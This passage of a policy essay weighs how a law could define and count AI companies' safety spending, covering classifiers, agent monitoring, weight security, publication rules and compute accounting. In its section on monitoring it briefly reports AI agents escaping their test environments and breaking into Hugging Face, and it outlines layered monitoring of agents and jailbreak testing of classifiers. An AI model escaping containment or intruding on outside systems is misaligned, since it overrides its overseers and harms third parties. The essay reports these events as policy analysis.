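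The new system increases computation by about 1 percent and wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the system's technical paper, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation from an intermediate version that ran a computationally intensive classifier on every exchange. Protection also improved, with testers finding one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak (a single trick that works on many different questions) in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

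The research thus produced a stronger safeguard, a smaller computing bill and fewer annoyed customers. The project would probably still count as safety spending under a main-purpose test, since a company that cared only about the bill and the customers could have switched the classifiers off. An inspector shouldn't disqualify safety research merely because it saves money, since companies are most likely to keep cheap safeguards.

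There is some evidence that the strictest safeguards lose business for the company that adopts them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists strong biological safeguards among measures that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei was defending the company's record, but Mowshowitz, who criticises the company at length in the same post, agrees that the listed measures came at substantial cost. If so, biological classifiers pass the but-for test. A filter that keeps a shop's chatbot from insulting customers may use the same technology but would fail the test. A statutory list should therefore name the harm that a classifier prevents, since "classifiers" alone would cover both.

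A newer method is harder to separate from capability work. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it answers, noting what kind of harm might be involved and how urgently a person should look. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Because the same model answers and assesses, its assessments improve as the model improves. The effect test is whether safety work adds to capability, and asking a finished model for an assessment adds none. A company that claimed training a more capable model was partly safety work, because it improves the assessments, would be applying the test in reverse.

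### Monitoring of AI agents

Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Developers now use many of them internally, including for AI research. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring them. Probes first check the agents' activations, then a model reviews their behaviour, and then another agent investigates. A further layer of automated investigation follows before human staff respond.

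The safety case is strong after the events of 2026. Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. The commercial case is strong for the same reason. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed at least one leading company by weeks to months. A company that catches a rogue agent early can avoid some of that delay.

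Monitoring also catches ordinary errors. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things an overseer may need to detect. Any business would pay to catch mistakes in work it relies on. Monitoring passes a purpose test, but it is probably less likely to pass a but-for test than it was before the incidents, because companies now have stronger commercial reasons to do it.

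The effect test is awkward to apply here too. Monitoring an agent doesn't make it more capable, but a company that can monitor its research agents closely can let more of them work unattended, which speeds up research. Under the statisticians' principle that a project belongs with the programme that needed it, a monitor that exists only because capability researchers use agents would count as capability spending. I doubt any legislature would want that outcome, and a drafter could avoid it by naming agent monitoring in the list.

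### Protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitors, and can train it to stop refusing. Protecting the weights therefore protects every other safeguard, but it also protects the developer's business. Parrack argues that America's lead in AI is largely illusory if China or another state can take it overnight by stealing weights, copying research secrets or training its own models on the outputs of American ones. Parrack is writing about national advantage, but a company has the same reason to fear competitors doing the same.

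An effect test is most generous to spending on protecting model weights. Even the strict version, which would reject most interpretability research, would credit the entire cost, because better security does not make a model more capable. An organisation test would usually credit none of it, because the work belongs to a security department. Under a purpose test, the answer depends on whether the company emphasises the danger to the public or the value of the secret in its documents, and it can truthfully emphasise either.

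The but-for test gives the most sensible answer because it can separate ordinary security from the extra protection needed against a hostile government. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, writes that leading developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state and would probably need help. If that is right, commercial motives have not been enough to make developers pay for this level of security. A list could include these extra measures and leave out the passwords, staff checks and network defences that any company with valuable secrets would buy.

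### Should a floor count running costs?

A classifier that checks every customer's request is a safety measure. Running it is not research, but improving it can be, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. It called this a research problem where progress might be hard to predict, and reached the goal in October.

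The argument for counting running costs is that they pay for the actual protection. AI Futures Project notes that some approaches to safety need a lot of compute in advance, to do the science, while others need it at runtime, for example to improve monitoring. If only research counted toward the required minimum, a company below the minimum might move chips from monitoring to experiments and leave the public less safe.

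However, the cost of screening rises with sales. In Dean and Larsen's two hypothetical allocations of a company's compute, the share for safeguard classifiers rises from 4 to 11 percent when the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The classifiers cost about a fifth as much as serving customers in both cases. A company could therefore nearly triple its reported safety share by selling more, without screening individual requests any better.

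Counting running costs as safety spending also penalises efficiency. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing for customers and Anthropic's percentages apply to it, it could report about $237 million of safety spending with the older classifiers, but only about $10 million with the newer ones. Switching to the better system would lose it $227 million of credit, which it might have to replace with other safety spending. A company close to its floor would therefore have a reason to keep the more expensive classifiers.

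For these reasons, a floor meant to increase research should probably exclude running costs. The law could cover safeguards separately, for instance by requiring them to withstand a certain level of attack, whatever they cost. Monitoring of internal agents is a harder case because its cost doesn't rise with sales, but the efficiency problem remains. If a legislature wants to credit running costs, it could put safeguard classifiers on a separate line from research, as Dean and Larsen do, and limit how much of the floor that line can satisfy.

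### The verdicts and the example developer

The table shows whether each kind of work counts as safety, using the strict version of the effect test and setting aside whether the law covers running costs.

| Work | Purpose | Effect | Organisation | Statutory list | But-for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| RLHF as a whole | No | No | Yes, if a safety team runs it | Only if drafters include it | No |
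| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes | Yes, if the tasks stay out of training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse classifiers | Yes, for serious harms | Yes | Depends who pays for the computing | Yes, by named harm | Yes, for biological weapons |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the department | Yes, if named | Less clearly since 2026 |
| Protection of weights | Unclear | Yes | Usually not | Only named extra measures | Only beyond ordinary security |

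No kind of work passes all five tests without qualification, and RLHF, the most expensive of the contested kinds, fails three of them. Whether the example developer meets its 10 percent floor depends mostly on how its RLHF spending is classified. The floor requires $1 billion of safety spending out of a total of $10 billion.

| What the law counts | Safety spending (million dollars) | Safety ratio | Meets the floor? |
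|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed safety work only | 500 | 5% | No |
| Also interpretability and evaluations | 500 + 300 = 800 | 8% | No |
| Also all RLHF | 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 | 20% | Yes |

The company does the same work and spends the same money in every row, so its compliance depends only on the definition. A purpose or but-for test would put its safety share at or slightly below 8 percent. The strict effect test would put it between 5 and 8 percent, because evaluations would count and interpretability probably would not. An organisation test could put it as high as 20 percent if the company's safety team ran RLHF.

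If interpretability and evaluations already count, the company is 200 million short of the floor, and it can make up the difference by persuading an inspector that one sixth of its RLHF spending is for safety.

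## Requiring publication instead of judging purpose

An inspector who has to rule on that sixth of the RLHF budget is in a weak position. The training serves both purposes, the company's engineers understand it far better than the inspector does, and a favourable ruling spares the company from moving $200 million out of other work. Part of AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal addresses this difficulty. The law would require the company to publish its research instead of asking auditors to judge what the research is for.

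The case against policing the line has three premises:

1. Most research advances both safety and capabilities.
2. The company knows more about its research than the regulator does.
3. The company gains if the regulator accepts a generous label.

The group states the first two outright and implies the third through its remedy, which changes what a company gains by cheating. Better access could give inspectors the knowledge they lack, and heavy fines could offset the company's gain, but neither would settle a case in which one experiment serves both purposes.

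### Is the line impossible to police?

AI Futures Project says that most research will "probably" be a mixture but gives no count. A company can sort separate safety and capability projects, however many it has of each. Single projects that produce both kinds of result are harder to classify, and nobody seems to know how much of the total they make up. Even a company's own sorting is rough. Gan notes that Anthropic's estimate for 2026, that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute, relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The labels were rough even though Anthropic had no required minimum to meet and could ask its own researchers what they were doing. Still, poor records may explain the roughness as well as real ambiguity does, and a company that had to report every year would keep better records.

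How much more a company knows than outsiders depends on what the law lets outsiders see. *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a questionnaire that METR sent to several companies for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Every question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

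METR later got much further at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data the company supplied over about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders with good access can evidently answer hard questions about a company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other people can't check the reasoning.

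That access was voluntary. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objects that a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it, then narrow the access once an audit would constrain its training. Another commenter replies that banks can't refuse their examiners, because a statute gives examiners the right to enter. A legislature that can impose a spending floor can also impose access, which would considerably weaken the second premise.

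The third premise holds for any company near its floor, while a company comfortably above its floor has no motive to stretch labels. No safety ratio exists, so there is no record of companies stretching labels to meet one, but the temptation would be large. Gan infers from Anthropic's registration statement for its stock-market listing that the company sells less computing than customers would buy, because it values using the chips for research more than the revenue they would earn. If so, a GPU-hour that a generous label frees for capability research is worth more to the company than a customer would pay for it.

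Together, the premises suggest that close cases may be common and will tend to go the company's way. That is a weaker conclusion than "a regulator can't draw the line". Whether it ruins a floor depends on how much spending falls into close cases. Dean and Larsen did propose such a line in November, although Dean had also worked on the August post.

### How the publication rule would work

AI Futures Project would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The 70 percent minimum is meant to slow AI development, so a legislature that wanted only a safety floor could adopt just the 25 percent minimum. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits. The group credits the idea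 to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

Auditors would mainly check that the company had published its code and results. The group reasons that a company would have no reason to use this compute for capability research, because it would pay the full cost while sharing the benefits with all its competitors.

I think this reasoning holds only if the company could otherwise save the money, and a binding minimum removes that option. The company must use the compute for something it will publish, and the chips cost the same whether they run safety or capability experiments, so it compares the private value of the two kinds of published work. Requiring publication makes capability research much less attractive, but not necessarily less attractive than safety research. If the safety research would bring the company nothing, and a published training method would bring it a few weeks'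 head start over its rivals, it will still prefer the training method.

The rule's second effect, which may matter more, is that openness makes egregious violations easy to notice, as the group points out. But a government can punish a violation only if the law defines safety research at least roughly. The publication rule therefore still needs a definition, though a much cruder one than a judged floor does.

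Leaving out shared overhead, the example developer uses $7,000 million of computing a year, so a 25 percent minimum would be $1,750 million. Its undisputed safety work, interpretability and evaluations use $500 million between them. Even if it published all its RLHF as well, it would reach only $1,500 million and miss the minimum by $250 million. The publication rule would also make the company decide whether the credit for RLHF is worth letting rivals read how it makes its assistant pleasant to use, whereas under a judged floor it would try to convince an inspector that the work is for safety.

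### A small start, with redactions

The group would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that the government could accept it even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. For the example developer, the minimum would be $350 million, which it could meet by publishing most of the safety work it already does. The government would adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the minimum to something like 25 percent.

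By default, a company would publish the results of every job run on this compute. It would also publish all the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors case by case. The auditors would have the complete records and would be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was published.

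These appeals bring back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid. Before letting a company redact part of an experiment, an auditor has to decide whether the hidden part would help someone build a stronger model. The auditor still has to make a judgement about capabilities, but only for a few pages of code instead of a whole research budget, which is less work as long as companies don't appeal over everything.

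AI Futures Project concedes a more serious drawback. If companies had to publish all their code and every intermediate output, they might keep their best production code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. The experiments would then study systems unlike the ones the company runs. This would most harm work that depends on the details of a particular model, such as building monitors that read its activations. Requiring more disclosure reduces what a company gains from disguised capability research, but it may also make safety research less informative about the company's newest models. The group is unsure how much disclosure to require.

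### Auditors who measure the spillover

The group's alternative is a floor that the government adjusts based on auditors' estimates of the capability spillover. The group calls this design "competitive" with the publication rule. It lets the company keep its research private, so experiments on production systems remain possible. It also handles mixed projects better, because auditors can report the size of the capability gain instead of giving a yes-or-no classification. The estimates would be difficult because they concern models that the company hasn't built yet.

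Gan's economic model gives some idea of what a good estimate could be worth. A regulator fixes the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in such things as how productive the research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. In three of them safety compute also advances capability, with five units of it doing as much as one unit of capability research. The speed of capability research, compared with a company that takes no extra precautions, is then

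relative speed = √[(capability share + 0.2 × safety share) ÷ (50 + 0.2 × 5)]

where 50 and 5 are the percentages that the unregulated company devotes to capability and safety research. If the regulator leaves capability research at 50 percent and raises safety to 14.5 percent, the formula gives √(52.9 ÷ 51), or research about 1.8 percent faster.

The regulator wants the lowest probability of catastrophe, but must limit both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. For each possibility, Gan compares the risk under the chosen fixed shares with the risk under the best fixed shares for a regulator who knew the truth. The difference is the added risk from not knowing the truth, and the regulator chooses the shares that minimize the largest difference across all the possibilities.

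In one setting, customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid AI progress. Once that period ends, all the compute that capability research no longer needs can serve them. Under these assumptions, the regulator chooses the fixed shares of 50 and 14.5 percent given above. The worst excess risk is 5.90 percentage points, in a case where these shares leave a 36.2 percent chance of catastrophe and an informed regulator could have reduced it to about 30.3 percent. Learning in advance whether spillover exists reduces the worst excess to zero, but learning whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce it.

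Spillover brings better models sooner, which partly offsets what customers lose when compute moves to safety. An informed regulator would therefore require more safety research, whereas the uninformed one requires too little. Accurate labels wouldn't fix this, because the regulator in the model already sees exactly how much compute each activity uses.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan takes the starting point, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by AI Futures Project and assumes the functions that link research to risk. Spillover in the model is either one fifth or zero, and the regulator learns which for free and without error, so the model can't show how useful a real auditor's rough estimate would be. It also has only one company, with no private aims, so it can't test a publication rule that works through rivals. I conclude only that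 auditors should probably prioritize measuring spillover over measuring how productive the safety research is.

### Objections to publication

Companies will object first that the rule exposes trade secrets. Openness was normal in the industry not long ago. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how capability grows with computing power and data. The secrets are worth far more now. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is close to what the publication rule would release. The METR employee, who would like to see *all* AI research made public, accepts that this would nearly wipe out the companies' intellectual property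 and erase much of America's lead over China. AI Futures Project limits its domestic rule to safety research. It thinks leaking algorithms is less desirable for America alone than under an international agreement, though this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A company that publishes a new way past its biological-weapons classifier before fixing the fault has told attackers how to use it. Publishing the tasks from a dangerous-capability evaluation could also help attackers, and would let any developer train on them, which spoils the test. AI Futures Project's example of an exception protects model architecture, so a statute would need a separate exception for hazardous findings. Auditors could hold the full record while the company publishes a summary. Work on evaluations and safeguards would probably need this exception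 often, so the publication rule suits interpretability better than work on misuse.

A company could also publish a lot of worthless research. It might repeat known experiments on larger models, because these use up GPU-hours and reveal nothing, or avoid studies whose results would embarrass it. Outsiders could at least see the research it published. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles and dates of companies' publications and used an AI model to estimate the probability that each was about safety. This is an easy way to detect a change in research topics, but titles don't show how much computing the work used or whether it was any good. Full code and results would allow a much better check, if somebody paid experts to read them.

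Requiring publication can also encourage free riding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research already, because they pay for it up front and others share the benefits. Publishing the results gives others even more of the benefit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a model of two companies racing towards disaster in which, at middling levels of trust, faster news about a rival can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. That model concerns halting development, but a company that expects to read a rival's safety results for free has a similar reason to delay its own safety research.

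Under a binding minimum, no company can meet its share by waiting for others to do the research, but companies still choose which research to do. Each will favour projects that help its own products and leave the expensive general questions to others. Letting companies donate compute could help, because a nonprofit with no model to sell has less reason to favour such projects. But the nonprofit would also need access to the newest models, and AI Futures Project's minimum covers only the chips.

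## Choosing the unit and the total: dollars, computing time or staff

A minimum that covers only chips also leaves out the people who use them, and safety research needs a lot of people. If interpretability and evaluations count, the example developer spends $800 million a year on safety, of which $300 million, or 38 percent, pays for staff. Staff account for only 20 percent of the company's total budget. Its safety ratio therefore differs depending on whether it is measured in dollars, computing time or staff.

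| What counts as safety | Share of money | Share of compute | Share of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed safety work only | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% | 300 ÷ 7,000 = 4.3% | 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10% |
| Also interpretability and evaluations | 800 ÷ 10,000 = 8% | 500 ÷ 7,000 = 7.1% | 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15% |
| Also all RLHF | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20% | 1,500 ÷ 7,000 = 21.4% | 500 ÷ 2,000 = 25% |

The compute and staff columns leave out the $1,000 million of shared overhead, which the company has not divided.

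With interpretability and evaluations included, the company passes a 10 percent floor measured in staff cost but fails one measured in money or compute. It could move a third of its safety staff, by cost, to capability work and still pass the staff test. To meet a money floor, it has to shift $200 million into safety, which it can spend on people, chips or both. A compute floor also requires $200 million more, but the company has to spend all of it on chips, which would help little if the safety team is short of researchers.

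Setting the ratio in dollars lets the people who run the research choose between computing time and staff, which is a good reason to prefer dollars. The main argument for compute is that outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips sit in known buildings and draw a lot of power, and the software that assigns jobs to them can keep records, though someone still has to verify which jobs are correctly labelled as safety work.

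Dollar figures also depend on what the company paid for each chip. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and blamed a fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. A company in that position could report more safety spending for the same number of GPU-hours by charging its expensive short-term chips to the safety team and its cheaper ones to everyone else.

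GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure, because some chips do more work per hour than others. Suppose a safety team runs old chips for 100,000 hours while everyone else runs new ones for 900,000 hours, and a new chip does four times as much work per hour. Safety accounts for 10 percent of the raw hours. Measured in new-chip hours, the team used 25,000 out of 925,000, or 2.7 percent. Dean and Larsen would therefore convert all hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and have each company publish its conversion ratios.

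A ratio based on staff would need to measure how researchers spend their time, since many split their week between safety and other work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking headcount and time allocation as two separate measures. They consider headcount relatively straightforward, while time allocation takes more effort to set up.

Automation makes staff an even worse unit. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A safety team that hands experiments to AI agents moves costs from salaries to computing, so its share of the company's staff costs could fall even as it does more research.

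One option is to use both money and compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out seven principles for laws that apply only to AI models above a certain development cost or amount of computing. One is to give cost and compute independent thresholds, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, replacing human-written data with machine-generated data saves money but takes much more compute.

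With a 10 percent floor on both money and compute, the example developer could comply by moving $200 million of compute from capability work to safety, which would bring both ratios to exactly 10 percent. Replacing $200 million of capability staff with safety staff would satisfy only the money floor. A double floor therefore removes some of the freedom in how to spend that makes dollars attractive as a unit. Setting the compute floor lower, at perhaps half the money floor, would keep most of that freedom and still stop a company from giving its safety researchers almost no chips.

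### What belongs in the total

The example developer's $10,000 million excludes the cost of serving customers. Suppose it spends another $5,000 million a year on chips for that. Including this spending lowers its ratio from 8 to 5.3 percent when measured in money (800 ÷ 15,000) and from 7.1 to 4.2 percent when measured in compute (500 ÷ 12,000). The staff ratio stays at 15 percent if the count excludes the people who run the service.

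This choice matters more for some companies than for others. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Total (million dollars) | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 9,700 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 314 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
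| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 312 | 59% | 3% | 38% |

The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. It calculated a $2.7 billion cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion.

If each company put 10 percent of its research compute into safety, safety would take about 6 percent of all compute at Anthropic, 8 percent at MiniMax and 9.5 percent at Z.ai. A floor on safety's share of all compute would therefore require the largest share of research compute from the company that uses the largest share of its compute to serve customers. A legislature might want that, since more customers can mean more harm. But a company could then fall below the floor because its sales grew, even if it cut no research, so a floor meant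 to increase safety research should probably exclude compute used to serve customers. The law would still have to count the compute used for customer traffic that the company later trains on.

A total can also be too narrow. Suppose the example developer spends $1,000 million of its capability compute on the final training runs that produce its released models, and the other $4,500 million on experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. If the law counted only safety work and final runs, the ratio would be 800 ÷ 1,800, or 44 percent.

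Casper and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but omitted the cost of R1, a stronger model it used to teach V3. Their first principle is to count all spending on a project's technical work, including discarded versions. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that companies count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded versions.

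Their principles would also let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. Examples include teaching a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national security risks. Under a threshold, this exemption removes a reason for companies to cut safety work to stay below the line. A ratio would have to change the principle, because the exempt work is the numerator and must also stay in the total. Otherwise the example developer would divide 800 by 9,200 and report 8.7 percent instead of 8 percent.

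Their definition of development also leaves out human labour, operations and the purchase of hardware. These omissions do little harm when the definition is used for a threshold, but in a ratio they would exclude all $300 million that the example developer spends on safety staff and would favour companies that own their chips over those that rent them.

#### Bought, leased and idle chips

Ownership of data centres is becoming a practical problem, because rent appears in the accounts month by month, while a purchase may cost several years' rent at once. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

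Suppose the example developer stops renting capability chips for $1,000 million a year and instead pays $4,000 million for replacements that last four years. If the law counts cash, the total rises to $13,000 million in the year of purchase and the ratio drops to 6.2 percent. For the next three years the total is $9,000 million and the ratio is 8.9 percent. Spreading the price over the four years keeps the ratio at 8 percent. A regulator should prefer this, because the research hasn't changed.

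Dean and Larsen define idle chips as those in spare machines kept in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in service. In their made-up company these take up 7 percent of compute, so leaving them out raises a research share of 4 percent only to 4.3 percent. The effect could be much larger at a company that has just opened a data centre or leased the wrong equipment. Gan notes that Anthropic warns investors it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A money total should include idle chips because the company pays for them. A compute total could exclude them, but a company near its floor would then have a reason to report capability jobs as downtime.

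#### Shares, suppliers and financing

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which cost no cash. Epoch AI includes them in its breakdown. If the example developer paid half of all staff compensation in shares, leaving them out would cut safety spending to $650 million and the total to $9,000 million, a ratio of 7.2 percent. The ratio would fall because staff pay makes up a larger part of safety spending than of total spending. But if shares are included, a change in their value also changes the ratio. If the share awards doubled in value, the ratio would rise from 8 to 8.6 percent even if nobody did any more research. Valuing the awards at a fixed share price for the whole reporting year would limit this effect.

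The total has to include outside suppliers, or a company could shrink it by outsourcing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter author capefearadvisors, cites reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that close to half went to Microsoft. A total limited to OpenAI's own staff and equipment would leave out the money paid to Microsoft. Casper and colleagues count purchases and outsourced work, and they treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so one partner can't do the capability research while the other reports the ratio.

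They exempt models and data that a developer downloads free from others, mainly because nobody can reliably find out what these cost to make. They would consider counting anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model to avoid counting its cost. An annual total for the whole company mostly closes this loophole by itself, because it includes what the company paid to train the half-finished model that year, whatever it did with the model afterwards.

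The total against which safety spending is measured should exclude financing costs. According to Sacra, Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 included $94.324 billion in non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, about five times the $18.808 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the same period. A safety budget of $1 billion would be 5.3 percent of the compute and infrastructure spending, but less than 1 percent of a total that also included the non-cash changes.

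Many of these items require estimates. For example, a developer that pays to use another company's model often can't know how much computing its questions took. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, but they also want an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. They suggest that regulators publish approved methods and tolerable margins of error. The margin can determine whether a company near its floor complies. If the floor is 10 percent and a company's actual safety spending is 9.5 percent of the total, overstating that spending by a tenth would raise the reported share to 10.45 percent, above the floor.

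Their last principle is to update the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. That may suit a threshold for new models, but a company has to plan its research budget well ahead. Changes to a ratio's accounting rules should probably apply only from the following year.

### What Anthropic's 6 percent measures

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. IT之家 reports that the company called the figure conservative because it excluded work that improves both capability and safety, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage does not directly measure its effort on safety.

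Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* explains who labelled the computing jobs or what rule decided that a job served both purposes. The more broadly "both" is defined, the less computing time is left in the safety category, so the true share under a particular law might be well above or below 6 percent.

The two reports also disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 says it is safety's share of the research done by AI, while EconoTimes says it is AI-driven research's share of all research compute. The second reading seems more likely, because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and such a limit requires knowing how much they use.

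Anthropic's caveat about compute is reasonable, though convenient for a company with a low percentage. The example developer's safety share is 7.1 percent of compute but 15 percent of staff cost. However, researchers who expect few chips can also choose projects that need few, which makes safety research seem to need little compute. The July figure can't distinguish between the two explanations.

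A single week is also a small sample when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. If 8 percent of this spending went to safety in the first half and 4 percent in the third quarter, the share for the nine months would be 5.9 percent, and a report on any one week could be far from that figure. A company that picked its own week could also choose one with a high safety share. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers all compute used in that period.

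To compare the 6 percent with a floor on all compute, a regulator would need to know how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. The preliminary filing for the company's stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), helps show this. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Gan similarly finds from "one frontier lab's" accounts for 2026 that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

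If research took 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, 6 percent of research compute would be 4.2 percent of the whole. The true share could differ, since compute that doesn't serve paying customers isn't necessarily research. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put research at only about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, which would lower the result to 3.6 percent. Either research's share changed within a year or the two sources count differently.

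Publication counts are a poor substitute for these measures, though outsiders sometimes use them to estimate safety's share. Companies rarely publish the research that most improves their leading models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. Counts can also understate safety's share. For example, Anthropic puts many safety results only on a separate alignment blog, which a count of its main research page would miss.

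### OpenAI's 20 percent

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI much more capable than people to do what people intend. Because "to date" fixed the total at its 2023 level, the pledge became a smaller share of the company's computing power as the company grew. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power triples each year.

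Suppose the company used 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, or 4,000 in all. The pledge could then mean very different amounts.

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original chips, kept for four years | 80 | 2% |
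| A fifth of the first year's computing time, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

The wording rules out only the first reading. The amount also depends on whether "secured" covers chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Including them could multiply either of the lower figures. In Gan's model, the total isn't frozen but doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much compute after six months.

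OpenAI appears to have fallen short of its pledge. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was to receive the computing time, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into the four-year pledge. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not state the pledge in GPU-hours, so outsiders cannot work out how far short it fell.

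## Dividing the cost of shared compute, staff and overhead

Even if a pledge were stated in exact GPU-hours, some costs would not clearly belong to any one team. The example developer spends $1,000 million a year on shared overhead, and so far its money ratio has counted all of this in the total and none of it in safety. This slightly understates safety spending, because the safety team also uses offices, electricity and recruiters. Including the team's share of overhead raises the ratio from 8 percent to between 8.7 and 9.5 percent, depending on how the company calculates that share.

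### Direct, indirect and joint costs

A direct cost, such as the salary of a researcher who works only on interpretability, belongs to a single activity. An indirect cost, such as headquarters rent, supports several activities. Companies group indirect costs into cost pools and divide each pool among activities in proportion to an allocation base, which is some measure of how much each activity uses the shared resources. If the base is staff cost and the safety team accounts for 15 percent of it, the team is charged 15 percent of the pool.

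A joint cost is the cost of a single piece of work that produces two results at once. Sheep farming is the textbook example, since no farmer can say how much of the feed went into the wool and how much into the meat. A training run that teaches a model both to write code and to refuse requests for poison also has a joint cost. Recording how long the chips ran doesn't show how to divide it, because every hour serves both purposes.

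### Rules for government contractors

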